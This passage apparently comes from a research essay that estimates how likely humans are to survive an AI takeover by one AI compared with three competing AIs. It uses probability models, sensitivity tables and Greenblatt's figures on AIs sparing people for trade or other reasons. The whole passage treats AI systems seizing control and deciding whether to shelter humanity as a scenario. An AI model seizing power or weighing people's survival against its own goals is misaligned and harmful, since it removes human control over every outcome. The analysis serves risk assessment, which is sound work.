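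The chance of extinction and the average share of people who die need separate estimates, because dividing power among several AIs can make extinction much less likely without saving any more people on average. Suppose a lone AI has a 40 per cent chance of sheltering everyone and otherwise lets everyone die. The chance of extinction and the average share of deaths are both 60 per cent. Now suppose three AIs each control a third of humanity, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of sheltering its own third. The average share of deaths is still 60 per cent, but the chance of extinction falls to 22 per cent.

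### An estimate for one AI and for three

With three AIs and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one would be willing to spend resources on keeping people alive was 29 per cent. Multiplying this by the central guesses for slack, lasting concern and success gives a 9 per cent chance that such an AI keeps some people alive, provided that people survive the takeover itself. The next table shows how the estimate changes when one input is varied at a time.

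| Input | Range | Chance that a payer keeps people alive |
|---|---|---|
| One AI would pay | 1% to 34% | 0.6% to 16% |
| A payer has slack | 30% to 85% | 4% to 12% |
| Its concern lasts | 40% to 95% | 5% to 12% |
| It succeeds against the others | 35% to 90% | 4% to 11% |
| Number of AIs | 2 to 5 | 7% to 10% |
| Correlation | 0.7 to 0.3 | 7% to 10% |

The estimate depends most on the chance that a given AI would use resources to keep people alive. Varying that chance across its range changes the result more than twentyfold, while no other input changes it by much more than a factor of three.

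Nine per cent is probably too low for bare survival. Secure borders would help with several steps at once, and an AI willing to shelter only 10,000 people could do so even in many races. Allowing for both raises the figure to about 14 per cent, so 12 per cent is a fair central guess.

A lone AI has an 18 per cent chance of being willing to spend resources to keep people alive, and it has no rivals to stop it. It could still lose its concern for people while redesigning itself, or fail through impatience or a mistake. If it has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of these two problems, the chance that it keeps people alive is about 15 per cent. Three AIs are therefore better than one only if a willing AI among them succeeds more than half the time. The central guesses put its chance of success at 29 per cent and the most optimistic figures put it at 73 per cent, so three AIs could be better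 or worse than one.

People might also survive because AIs expect outsiders to reward them for sparing people, or because the AIs don't want to expand quickly. Greenblatt's 75 per cent for trade is near the top of the plausible range for such reasons, and a sceptical reader's figures for trade add up to about 8 per cent. This estimate uses 30 per cent, a guess between the two. These reasons depend little on the number of AIs, but a race could stop an AI from acting on them, so suppose they work only two-thirds as often with three AIs. Some people also have to survive the takeover and any AI that wants them dead. With one AI, Greenblatt's figures give a 91 per cent chance of this. With three, the other figures already allow for hostile AIs, so this step covers only the takeover, which some people have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

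| Chance that a lone AI spares people for other reasons | Survival with one AI | Survival with three AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 37% | 27% |
| 75% | 72% | 50% |

In the middle case, humans avoid extinction in 37 per cent of single-AI takeovers and 27 per cent of takeovers by three AIs. The highest estimate for a single AI is close to the 75 per cent survival that Greenblatt's estimate implies, so most of the difference between 37 and 75 per cent comes from how much weight each estimate gives to outside rewards.

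The ten-point gap between one AI and three is smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and it depends on the guesses about races. Suppose that slack, lasting concern and success all take their most optimistic values, and that other reasons work nine-tenths as often with three AIs as with one. The chance of survival with three AIs is then 38 per cent in the middle row, about the same as with one. In the top row it is 24 per cent with three and 20 per cent with one. In the bottom row one AI is still safer, at 72 per cent compared with 67 per cent for three, because additional AIs help little when people would probably survive anyway, and they can still start a war.
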